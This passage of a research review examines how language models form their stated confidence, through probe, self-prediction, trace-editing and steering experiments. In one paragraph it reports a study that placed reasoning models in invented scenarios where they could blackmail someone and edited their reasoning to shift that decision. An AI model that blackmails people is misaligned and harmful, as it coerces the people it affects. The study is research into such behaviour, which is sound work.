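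Cao and colleagues conclude that models can usefully estimate their own accuracy but don't use the estimate to decide how much to reason. In some of these models, the more confident answers had longer reasoning, and confidence still predicted correctness. Devic and colleagues found that shorter traces tend to be correct, so confidence isn't just a measure of length.

### Looking for a private signal in the hidden states

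In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues looked for information about a model's accuracy in its hidden states before it began to answer. They had Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answer questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K), and marked each answer right or wrong.

They then ran each question through a model again and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, in every fifth layer. Call the model whose success they wanted to predict the target, and the model that supplied the hidden states the source. A probe $f$ takes the source's hidden state $h$ for the question $q$ and predicts whether the target's answer is right:

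$$\hat{y}_{target} = f\bigl(h(q;\, M_{source})\bigr).$$

A probe that reads the target model's own hidden states can use any private information in them, while a probe that reads a different model's hidden states can use only what that model can get from the question. Both probes train on the target's graded answers, so neither has better training data, as one side does in many comparisons with an outside reader.

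On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states predicted its success little or no better than other models' hidden states did. Gemma's hidden states had an advantage in predicting its own success on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting Qwen's and Llama's success, so they probably represent questions better in general.

#### Why agreement hides the signal

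Ashuach and colleagues argue that this test could miss a private signal, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Llama's hidden states show that Llama will succeed on a question, Qwen will usually succeed on it too.

Suppose each model has a private signal that is right about its own success 70% of the time, and that two models agree on 80% of questions. Llama's signal is then right about Qwen in

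$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

of all cases. Qwen's own signal is only 8 percentage points better, and Llama can make up for that if its hidden states represent the question better. On questions where exactly one of the two models succeeds, Llama's signal is right about Qwen only 30% of the time, and the difference grows to 40 points.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on only these disagreements, without retraining them. In these cases the target always fails when the outside model succeeds, so a retrained probe could have learned to reverse the outside model's signal.

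#### What remained on the disagreements

On factual questions, the model's own hidden states now gave the better prediction in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and every difference was statistically significant. The published advantage of about 5% is easy to misread, since it is not a difference of 5 points in AUROC. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own hidden states make up:

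$$\frac{A_{self} - A_{outside}}{1 - A_{outside}},$$

where $A$ is the AUROC of each probe.

The effect was small in a further analysis, which added the larger Qwen-3-32B to the comparison. When Gemma answered TriviaQA questions, the probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC 0.034 higher than the outside probe, averaged over layers. That is 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, which puts the outside probe at about 0.50, or chance, and Gemma's own probe at about 0.53. At the best layer, the improvement was 0.081 and Gemma's own probe reached about 0.56, but choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the improvement.

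Even this small difference may overstate what a model's hidden states reveal about itself. In the invented example, Llama's signal predicted Qwen's success worse than chance on the disagreements because it correctly tracked Llama's own success. Part of the measured difference can likewise arise because information specific to the outside model makes its probe less accurate on the target. A difference still requires some model-specific information in at least one of the networks, and it appeared with each of the three models as the target.

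Where the difference appears in the network is consistent with a private memory signal. The difference was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through, and then grew. Other research has found that models retrieve facts in the middle layers. If a network has stored information about the Order of the Elephant well, retrieving it may leave a trace in these layers that another network can't reproduce from the question.

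In a separate control, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. Hidden states computed from these lists preserved 54% to 75% of the probes' advantage over chance on the three factual datasets. Much of the prediction therefore depends on which people, places and things a question mentions. This information is partly public, since any model trained on enough text can distinguish obscure names from famous ones. But a model's familiarity with a name also depends on its own training, so a signal based on familiarity could be partly private.

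#### No advantage in mathematics

On mathematical questions, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage, even on questions where the models disagreed. On MATH, the averaged differences with Qwen-3-32B included ranged from −0.011 to −0.004. On GSM1K, another model's hidden states mostly did better, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage is missing in mathematics because a problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can detect. Another reason may be that the models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of working before they answered. When the probe read their internal states at the end of the question, it was still largely undecided whether they would make a mistake. But on a factual question, the network has little left to do once it has retrieved the fact. The missing advantage in mathematics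 therefore doesn't rule out a private signal that develops during the reasoning.

### From a hidden signal to a stated figure

A model's hidden states can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements in which probes on hidden states distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while the model's stated confidence on the same questions was close to chance. Most of that information may also be available to other models, though. In *Masked by Consensus*, probes on another model's hidden states did about as well on the full test sets as probes on the model's own, so a probe AUROC of 0.7 doesn't prove that a model has private knowledge of its accuracy.

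In Xiao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, neither model predicted its own success from the question better than the other model predicted it. These predictions were token probabilities after training on about 10,000 marked examples, so they show what training can elicit from a model, which may be more than the model would say unprompted.

In the same work, Qwen3-8B was trained to judge answers using records of answers marked right or wrong. Its AUROC on its own answers was 0.835 when it learned only from its own record and 0.867 when it learned from the records of eight models, including itself. The gain shows that a model can learn a good deal about its own successes and failures from those of other models. It doesn't test for a private signal, because both versions started from the same weights and had the same access to their hidden states. Even with the answers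 hidden, training on the combined records raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points over training on a single model's record.

A small part of what the predictor learned was specific to each model. When Xiao and colleagues removed the name of the model that had answered, the predictor's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%. Learning these differences doesn't require introspection, because a predictor can learn from outside that one model is weak at law and another at chemistry.

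#### Training models to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported an early positive result in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second letter of their answer to a prompt would be, or whether the answer would be an even number. The models had to reply without any chain of thought. Because the questions asked for a property of the answer, the models could not just answer the prompt as usual.

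Without training, the models were about as accurate at predicting their own behaviour as a strategy of always guessing the most common response. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether this reflected self-knowledge or only what the model had learned from the examples, they trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

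| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model was better at predicting itself, so greater general ability can't explain the advantage. GPT-4o stopped improving at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap.

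The result most relevant to confidence is that training moved Llama's predictions about its own answers much closer to its real distribution, even though the training data included only each model's most likely answer, not how likely it was. For example, if a model asked to name an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. On one task, the average deviation from Llama's real distribution fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 after training to predict another model.

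Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property of that answer. It could similarly compute a probability for "Denmark" and report it as "80% sure". This would clearly be internal access, because the probability would not yet appear in any text. But the probability would reflect only how strongly the model favours its answer, and a model can strongly favour a popular misconception.

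The advantage was also narrow. The models failed at questions about their longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, which they probably can't simulate in a single pass. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged (74.5% against 76.5%), although this task seems close to estimating its own confidence.

#### Why later tests found less

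Blandfort and Pawar had models predict their accuracy in different subjects of the MMLU exam. When the models saw the exact questions, their predictions correlated with their real accuracy across subjects at 0.43. Their predictions for capable AI agents in general correlated with it almost as well, at 0.40. The average of other models' self-predictions correlated with it at 0.62, and other models' measured accuracy at 0.83.

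A model asked to predict its own accuracy therefore seems to report mostly how hard the questions look. It also showed a bias, predicting higher accuracy for itself than for AI agents in general. Enabling reasoning improved the predictions that two of the three frontier models tested made about themselves, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general.

These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who chose tasks on which the models behaved differently, such as completing a sequence of animals. Self-knowledge could add little on exam subjects because so little about them is specific to one model.

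Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Training on single prompts helped models predict their responses to other single prompts, but not how often they would do something across many situations.

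Their explanation is that a network computes its response to a prompt while processing it, so training can connect this computation to a report. No single pass computes a rate over many situations. Confidence in one answer is closer to the single-prompt case, so Blandfort and Pawar's poor results for rates may be weak evidence about it. When a model reads the question about the Order of the Elephant, its hidden states may already favour Denmark to some degree. Binder and colleagues showed that models can learn to report this kind of tendency, but the models needed thousands of training examples.

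## Editing, hiding or replacing the written reasoning

If a model infers its stated confidence from its chain of thought, changing the chain of thought should change the confidence. Researchers have tested this by replacing parts of the chain of thought, hiding it from the model, or cutting it short.

Replacing part of a trace leaves the question and the rest of the text unchanged, but the model computes new hidden states from the new words.

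Attention masking leaves text in its place in the sequence but stops later tokens from using the masked tokens' hidden states. Researchers also use this technique to locate confidence inside a network. A model can read an earlier word only through that word's hidden states, so masking the word also hides anything else the network had computed there.

Cutting the trace leaves everything before the cut unchanged, including the hidden states. The researcher can supply the same final answer after every cut, so that a change of answer doesn't affect the confidence.

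Editing, hiding or replacing the written reasoning changes both the visible text and the model's hidden states, so a resulting change in stated confidence could come from the text or the states. If the confidence stays the same, the model is making little use of either.

### Replacing the reasoning in a small vision model

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, used all three interventions on models that take images as well as text. They mainly tested Qwen3-VL-4B, an ordinary chat model with 4 billion parameters, prompted to think step by step. They compared it with VL-Calibration-4B, a version trained further to improve its stated confidence. Qwen3-VL gives one confidence score from 0 to 10, while VL-Calibration gives separate scores for its perception of the image and for its reasoning.

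They divided each trace into a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote five alternative versions of the description or the reasoning, and for the answer they substituted other candidates. They then compared the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ that the model gave to each confidence figure after two different versions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

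$$JSD(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Yang and colleagues counted confidence as nearly unchanged if the divergence was 0.1 or less. The table gives the share of comparisons that met this threshold on four sets of maths problems with images.

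| Replaced part | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is largely independent of the trace, and that calibration training can make this worse. The first claim is too strong for the reasoning part of the trace. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was instructed to solve the problem in a different way and keep the same final answer, yet Qwen3-VL's confidence changed noticeably in about four fifths of the comparisons. A careful reader who saw two sound arguments for the same answer would have no reason to be more confident in that answer after one argument than after the other.

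In most comparisons, the model's confidence hardly changed when the answer didn't match the reasoning. This result is harder to defend, because any attentive reader should become suspicious if the reasoning arrives at 12 and the answer below it is 15.

The divergence also doesn't measure how far confidence moves. Suppose a model gives 9 a probability of 0.8 and 4 a probability of 0.2, and after an edit gives each 0.5. Its expected confidence falls from 8.0 to 6.5, but the divergence is only 0.05, which counts as nearly unchanged. If a model instead switches from giving 9 with certainty to giving 8 with certainty, its confidence falls by only one point, but the divergence reaches its maximum of 0.69.

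Part of the increase after calibration training may come from how Yang and colleagues measured it. For VL-Calibration, they averaged the divergences of its two confidence figures, one for the reasoning and one for the image. If new reasoning changes the reasoning figure by 0.18 and leaves the image figure alone, the average is 0.09, which counts as nearly unchanged. With other training methods, confidence became somewhat less independent of the trace, so the increase isn't a general effect of calibration training.

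### Hiding the trace from the model

In the masking experiment, Yang and colleagues hid 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the trace's tokens, chosen at random, and left the answer visible. Confidence fell modestly as the hidden share rose to 75%, but in every model they tested, it went up when the whole trace was hidden. They argue that a model that really assessed its reasoning would lose confidence steadily as more of it was hidden.

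That would be true if traces were always reassuring, but they may also contain dead ends and doubts, and a reader who can no longer see these should become more confident. R1-Distill became overconfident when Yoon and colleagues deleted its hedges. Random masking also leaves fragments, and with 75% of the tokens hidden, the model may be less confident after reading a garbled argument than after reading none. The decline up to that level of masking shows that the visible part of the trace had some effect.

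### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

Yang and colleagues turned the comparison between a visible and a fully masked trace into a measure, the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS). Its self version is

$$TGS_{self} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,I)}\bigl[\mu(C \mid \tau) - \mu(C \mid \tau_{masked})\bigr], \qquad \mu(C) = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\,P(C=c).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $I$ the image, $\tau$ the model's own trace and $\mu(C)$ its expected confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the average amount by which seeing the trace raises confidence. Yang and colleagues interpret a score near zero to mean that confidence does not respond to the trace, and a negative score to mean that it responds in the wrong direction.

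However, a model can rely heavily on its trace even when this average is zero. Suppose a model would state a confidence of 0.6 for every answer without its trace. With the trace, it states 0.8 for the half of its answers whose traces are convincing and 0.4 for the half whose traces are full of dead ends. If the first half are all right and the second half all wrong, the model's AUROC is 1 entirely because of the trace. Its TGS-self is still 0, the same as that of a model that never uses its trace.

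A second version, TGS-pair, avoids this problem by comparing the confidence a model gives to a good trace and to a flawed one. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model, questions from ten benchmarks along with the correct answers, and had it write good traces. They then introduced a single error into the image description, the reasoning or the answer. TGS-pair is the average drop in confidence across these three kinds of error.

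| Measure | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| TGS-self | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

Single errors lowered confidence by less than 0.1 on average. Such a small drop is partly reasonable, because an error in the description or the reasoning left the correct final answer in place. A model that checked the answer for itself could miss an arithmetic error and still be right to stay confident. The errors were also small, changing about 1% of the words in a typical reasoning passage. When InternVL3.5-8B, another vision model, saw good and flawed reasoning side by side, it identified the flawed version 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much such a reader's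 confidence would drop.

The second and third rows together show that after calibration training, the models became much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, while the average effect of seeing the trace fell to about zero. VL-Calibration must therefore have learned to use something that differs between questions or answers within a benchmark. Yang and colleagues suspect that calibrated models learn how often they are right at each level of difficulty. They didn't recalculate the AUROC with the trace masked, which would show how much the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones depends on the trace.

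### Confidence after the model's own "wait"

Because edited or hidden text is unusual input for a model, Yang and colleagues also looked at expressions of doubt that the models had generated themselves, such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". At least one of these appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL's traces and 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. They cut off each of these traces at two points, just before the expression and at the end of its sentence, then added the original final answer to each version and measured the model's confidence.

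The stated confidence didn't fall systematically. The two figures were within 0.02 of each other in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for VL-Calibration. In one example, Qwen3-VL hesitated six times, gave a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10.

When a reasoning model writes "wait", the word may be only weak evidence that the model is unsure. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* examined traces from three text models with 32 billion parameters. About 87% of the traces proposed the same answer repeatedly and no other, and the average across all traces was about eight proposals. After a proposal in the middle of a trace, the next word was "wait", "but", "hmm" or something similar at least half the time. Most of these words therefore introduced another check of an answer that didn't change.

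The models' stated confidence was also only weakly related to whether they stopped after a proposal or continued (the rank correlation was 0.15, and the maximum possible was 0.59 because the two outcomes were not equally common). A reader who knew that continuing had little to do with confidence would be right to ignore most instances of "wait". Yang and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against self-reading, although this explanation works less well for a model that ignores "I made a mistake".

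Other wording may affect models in ways that people wouldn't expect. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, found that tentative phrases such as "options hmm let" were among those in traces that go with a higher probability of the chosen answer, while phrases about checking for mistakes were among those that go with a lower one. They then told models either to avoid the phrases linked to high probability or to use them. Both instructions lowered the calibration error in R1-Distill and both of the ordinary models they tested, so the instruction itself may have mattered more than the phrases. Their main measure was also the probability of the answer, which reasoning inflates, rather than stated confidence. Still, how doubtful a trace sounds to a person is a poor standard for how a model should react to it.

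### Swapping the answer in text-only models

Stated confidence can also be insensitive to the answer in text-only models. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, exam and logic questions. They compared the models' confidence distributions when the same question was followed by different answers, and most of the divergences were close to zero. When they replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, the models they examined still stated high confidence.

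These models answered briefly, without a long reasoning trace, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reasoning model reads its reasoning to state its confidence. But it does show that stated confidence can look like a judgement about an answer while depending almost entirely on the question and the instructions. The stated confidence also barely separated correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56 across three models and three datasets.

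Seo and colleagues then trained the models on one to two thousand pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, rewarding high confidence in the right answer and low confidence in the wrong one. A confidence score that depends only on the question can't satisfy this objective. On general knowledge questions, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and Gemma's from 0.53 to 0.77, and confidence now fell when the padding replaced the answer. Llama also improved from 0.51 to 0.69 on MMLU exam questions, which it wasn't trained on. Models of this size can therefore take the answer into account, but they don't do so by default.

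### The same trace in different surroundings

Stated confidence can also change when the trace stays the same. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took traces that Qwen3-32B had written for 500 maths problems, removed the last 64 tokens of each, and inserted a sentence that had the model choose one of ten confidence grades. In some runs they put irrelevant passages from Shakespeare's plays before the problem, and in others they put an unrelated earlier exchange there. The model nearly always chose one of the top two grades, so the table shows how often it chose the highest.

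| Where the model wrote the trace | Problem alone | After 128 tokens of Shakespeare | After 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | After an unrelated exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |

In the first row, the same traces got the highest grade much more often when irrelevant text came before them. The effect was smaller when confidence was on a scale from 0 to 99, with the share of top scores rising from 85.9% to 90.4%. In the first column, different traces for the same problems also got different grades in the same context. Both the trace and its context therefore affect the grade, but the difference between the two sets of traces shrank to 5 percentage points when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before them.

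This result shows that confidence doesn't depend on the trace alone. It doesn't rule out self-reading, because people also read less carefully when they are distracted, and another model might rate the trace just as generously after reading the same amount of Shakespeare. The internal-access explanation can also account for the result, since the hidden states over the trace depend on everything that comes before it. The question-based explanation can account for it only if the model has a habit of responding to the form of the whole prompt, because the problem stayed the same.

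Rodionov and colleagues also had the model continue the shortened traces. It finished reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases when given the problem alone, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came first. The irrelevant text seems to have made the model more ready to stop reasoning as well as more confident, which fits Kumaran's view that stated confidence expresses a readiness to commit to an answer.

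A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models exam questions with a proposed answer, worded identically whether it appeared as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When the answer appeared as their own reply, the models' confidence was on average 0.18 higher if they stated a percentage and 0.27 higher if they chose a verbal grade. Any experiment that moves a trace or an answer from the model's reply into a new prompt may change the model's confidence for this reason alone.

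### Why 32-billion-parameter text models seem more sensitive

Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's calibration became much worse when they deleted the alternatives and backtracking from its traces. When Rodionov and colleagues kept only the first half of each Qwen3-32B trace, the share of highest grades fell from 62.0% to 38.0%. These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways.

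Deleting the alternatives removes evidence of doubt, and cutting a solution in half removes the part that completes it, so either edit should change any reader's confidence. Yang and colleagues instead replaced one argument with another that reached the same answer, which gives a reader much less reason to change its confidence. They also measured changes in each confidence distribution, while Yoon and colleagues measured calibration over a whole dataset, so we can't compare the size of the effects directly.

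Model size may contribute, but the evidence from Yang and colleagues' experiments is mixed. Before calibration training, the 8-billion-parameter model had higher scores than the smaller one on both Trajectory-Grounding Scores. But replacing the image description left confidence nearly unchanged more often in the larger model (64–73% of comparisons, against about 40% in the smaller one). How the model was trained is at least as plausible a cause. Qwen3-VL is an ordinary chat model, and Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration of such models mostly did not improve over the course of a trace, even at 32 billion parameters.

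A model can also disregard its trace when it has an image to check. If the trace gives a triangle's side as 5 cm and the image shows 7 cm, the model can go back to the image. This could explain why confidence depended less on the image description than on the reasoning. It can't explain the whole pattern, because Seo and colleagues found that confidence was similarly insensitive to the answer when there were no images. Vision models are also able to use their traces. When Welch and colleagues had a vision model reason and answer repeatedly within a conversation, the probability of it repeating its answer was close to 1 after a single round. The earlier text strongly affected the model's next answer, so a failure to read the trace doesn't explain the weak effects on stated confidence.

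#### Whether edited text looks foreign

A model might also discount text that it wouldn't have written itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models in invented scenarios where the models could blackmail someone, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' traces. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences that the same model had written in another context had little effect on the decision. Sentences that the model produced at that point in the trace, selected for the same meaning, had much larger effects. Whether a sentence fits the reasoning around it seems to matter more than who wrote it.

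If confidence behaves like these decisions, experiments that use another model's edits will underestimate how much confidence depends on the trace. Yang and colleagues' first experiment used replacement reasoning from another model. But Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to edit the traces and still found large effects, so the use of another model's text alone doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

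Models are also poor at recognising such edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four large open reasoning models that their traces might have been altered. The models were mostly only slightly better than chance at detecting alterations, even when the whole trace came from another model. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. They were about as good at detecting changes to other models' traces as to their own. When told that one step had changed, they could often find an irrelevant insertion, but almost never a paraphrased or missing step. These results make it less likely that foreign-looking text distorts the confidence experiments, but they don't rule it out, because an edit can affect a model that can't report it.

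### What unchanged confidence can mean

Suppose someone replaces the hesitant trace about the Order of the Elephant with one that names Denmark immediately, and the model still states 85%. The figure evidently did not come from the hesitation. It may come from hidden states at the question or the answer that reflect how well the model has learned the fact, or the model may give 85% for most trivia questions. Both explanations predict that the figure will stay the same, because the edit left the question and the answer unchanged.

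If a model's confidence doesn't change when its reasoning is replaced, that is also evidence against one form of internal access, in which the model's estimate develops while it reasons. Replacing the reasoning would replace the hidden states that contain this estimate, so the confidence should change. Only an estimate that the model can compute from the question and the answer would stay the same, and that is much closer to what the question-based explanation describes.

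The same problem arises when a model is equally well calibrated before and after reasoning. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) reports this for a 3-billion-parameter model trained to state its confidence on school maths problems, and takes this as a sign that the confidence reflects internal uncertainty. But a model that had learned which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong would produce the same result.

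Changing the answer separates the two explanations better. If the trace and answer both give "Sweden", a model whose hidden states favour Denmark should become less confident, while a model with a fixed figure for trivia questions will still output 85%. The results for the small chat models that Seo and colleagues tested are closer to the fixed figure. The models' confidence hardly depended on the answer, and its AUROC was 0.56 at best, so it can't have contained much private information about the question either.

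VL-Calibration is harder to interpret because its confidence also changed little in most comparisons when the answer changed, yet it separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.76. Editing the trace leaves the problem the same, so it can't show whether the model recognises problems that are hard for any model or those that are hard for it in particular.

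## Where stated confidence is computed inside the model

Editing a chain of thought changes both the text and the model's hidden states. Researchers who run a model themselves can also change the hidden states without changing the text. If the stated confidence then changes, the altered states must have contributed to it.

A team at Google DeepMind used this approach in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to find out when a model forms its confidence. The model might assess its answer only when asked for a rating, by looking back at the question and the answer, which the team calls just-in-time computation. Or it might assess the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result in its hidden states and retrieve it when asked, which the team calls cached retrieval.

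### Changing hidden states directly

Suppose a prompt contains the question about the Order of the Elephant and the answer "Denmark", followed by a line break and a request for one of ten confidence grades, ending with "Confidence:". The line break is the post-answer token, and the last colon is the final token. The hidden states at the post-answer token can't reflect the request, because it comes later. If they already contain the model's confidence, the model computed it before reading the request.

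Steering adds a direction to a hidden state. The researcher averages the hidden states at one token and layer over answers with high stated confidence, does the same for answers with low stated confidence, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference $v$ then goes into a new run:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

If the stated confidence rises when $\alpha$ is positive and falls when $\alpha$ is negative, the later computation responds to that direction at that point in the network.

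Patching starts by damaging the input. The researcher replaces the initial vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other answers, which makes the confidence collapse, and then copies a single hidden state from the undamaged run into the damaged one. The share of the lost confidence $c$ that comes back is

$$recovery = \frac{c_{patched} - c_{damaged}}{c_{clean} - c_{damaged}}.$$

In swapping, researchers copy a hidden state from a run on one question into a run on another. For example, they might take the state just after a doubtful answer about chemistry and put it into the run about Denmark. If that state contains information about confidence, the rating for the Denmark answer should fall. If it contains only information about chemistry, the rating may change, but not in any particular direction. Researchers can also test whether the model needs a hidden state by replacing it with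 an average over many answers, which is called noising.

Attention blocking is the masking technique from the experiments on edited traces. Applying it to different pairs of tokens in turn shows which route the information takes.

Probes can't replace these interventions, because a hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use for its rating. In Gemma 3 27B, probes found information about confidence at several tokens where steering had no effect.

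### From the answer to the rating in Gemma 3 27B

The team had Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, rate its answers to TriviaQA questions without any reasoning. The answers were usually only a few tokens long, and GPT-4o-mini found no hedging words in them, so such words can't explain the effects.

The steering direction came from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the direction doesn't just separate right answers from wrong ones. Steering at the post-answer token moved the stated confidence up or down as intended, most strongly at layers 21–25. At the final token, the effect peaked at layers 30–35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the post-answer token, or at the colon right before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token. The earlier peak at the post-answer token fits cached retrieval,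 in which the confidence forms there and reaches the final token several layers later.

Patching gave the same order. When the team damaged the answer, Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest grade. Restoring the post-answer state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4%). If confidence had dropped from 0.85 to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the final token in the late layers recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, as expected, because the model computes the rating directly from that state.

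In the swap experiment, replacing the post-answer state of a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. The effect was strongest at layer 26. It was larger than the effect of swapping states between answers with similar confidence, so the post-answer state contains information about confidence that carries over to an unrelated question.

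The collapse after the damage also bears on the question-based explanation, because Gemma 3 27B seems to depend much more on the answer than the smaller chat models that Seo and colleagues tested. Those models still stated high confidence when padding replaced the answer, though padding tokens and averaged vectors are different kinds of damage.

All these methods might push the network into states that never normally occur. The team reports that the altered states stayed within the natural range, but the stronger of its two main steering settings moved them slightly outside it. At the post-answer token, the cosine similarity between these altered states and the original ones was 0.992 to 0.994, while natural states at that position mostly have a similarity of at least 0.998 to one another. The main result probably doesn't depend on unnatural states, though, because the weaker setting stayed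 within the range and equally large changes at the next token had no effect.

#### The route to the final token

Attention blocking tests whether the final token attends to the question and answer. The full prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the answer and the rating, so the team also used a short prompt that only asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
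|---|---|---|
| Full | Final token to question and answer | about 10% |
| Full | Final token to the token after the post-answer token (control) | about 10% |
| Full | All later tokens to the post-answer token | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens to the answer | 70% |
| Full | The same, but the post-answer token can still use the answer | 40% |
| Short | Final token to question and answer | about 10% |
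| Short | Final token to the post-answer token | about 21% |
| Short | Post-answer token to the answer | about 20% |

Hiding the question and the answer from the final token had no more effect than the control with either prompt, so the model doesn't compute its confidence by rereading them at the final token. With the short prompt, hiding the post-answer token from the final token changed twice as many ratings, mainly at layers 30–36. Hiding the answer from the post-answer token had its effect earlier, at layers 22–28. The information evidently passes from the answer to the post-answer token and from there to the final token.

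With the full prompt, hiding only the post-answer token from the final token made no difference, probably because the information can also travel through the tokens in between. A form of just-in-time computation could still occur in these tokens, since they include the request to rate the answer and can use the answer directly. When only the post-answer token could use the answer, 40% of ratings still changed, so other tokens must contribute, and some of them come after the request. The team describes cached retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one.

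The prompt also opens by telling Gemma that it will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. Nothing up to the post-answer token indicates that a rating will follow, but the opening makes some kind of review likely. The experiments therefore don't show that a model forms the same state after every answer in an ordinary conversation.

The team found much the same pattern with ratings from 0 to 100, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and on maths and exam questions, although swaps gave weaker results on the exam questions.

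### What the post-answer state contains

Gemma's stated confidence depends only slightly on the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Six summaries of these probabilities, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Gemma's internal state after the answer explained a further 38%.

Gemma's stated grades might have predicted correctness better if they had drawn more on its token probabilities. On the same questions, the average token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the stated grade. Kumaran found a larger difference on multiple-choice questions. In four models without reasoning, the probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the stated grades. Token probabilities are the clearest example of information that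 a reader of the text lacks. If models had full access to their internal uncertainty, we would expect their stated confidence to be at least as informative as these probabilities.

The team thinks the 38% suggests that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question. That is plausible, but the figure only shows that token probabilities don't account for this part of the confidence. That part could also reflect the subject of the question or the familiarity of the names in it. The 38% also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where changes to the post-answer state had the most effect.

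Probes at the colon before the answer, where the model has already processed the whole question, explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the post-answer token. These probes used a different setting, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 38%. Most of the confidence therefore depends on which answer follows the question, which is hard to explain if Gemma just has a fixed figure for each type of question.

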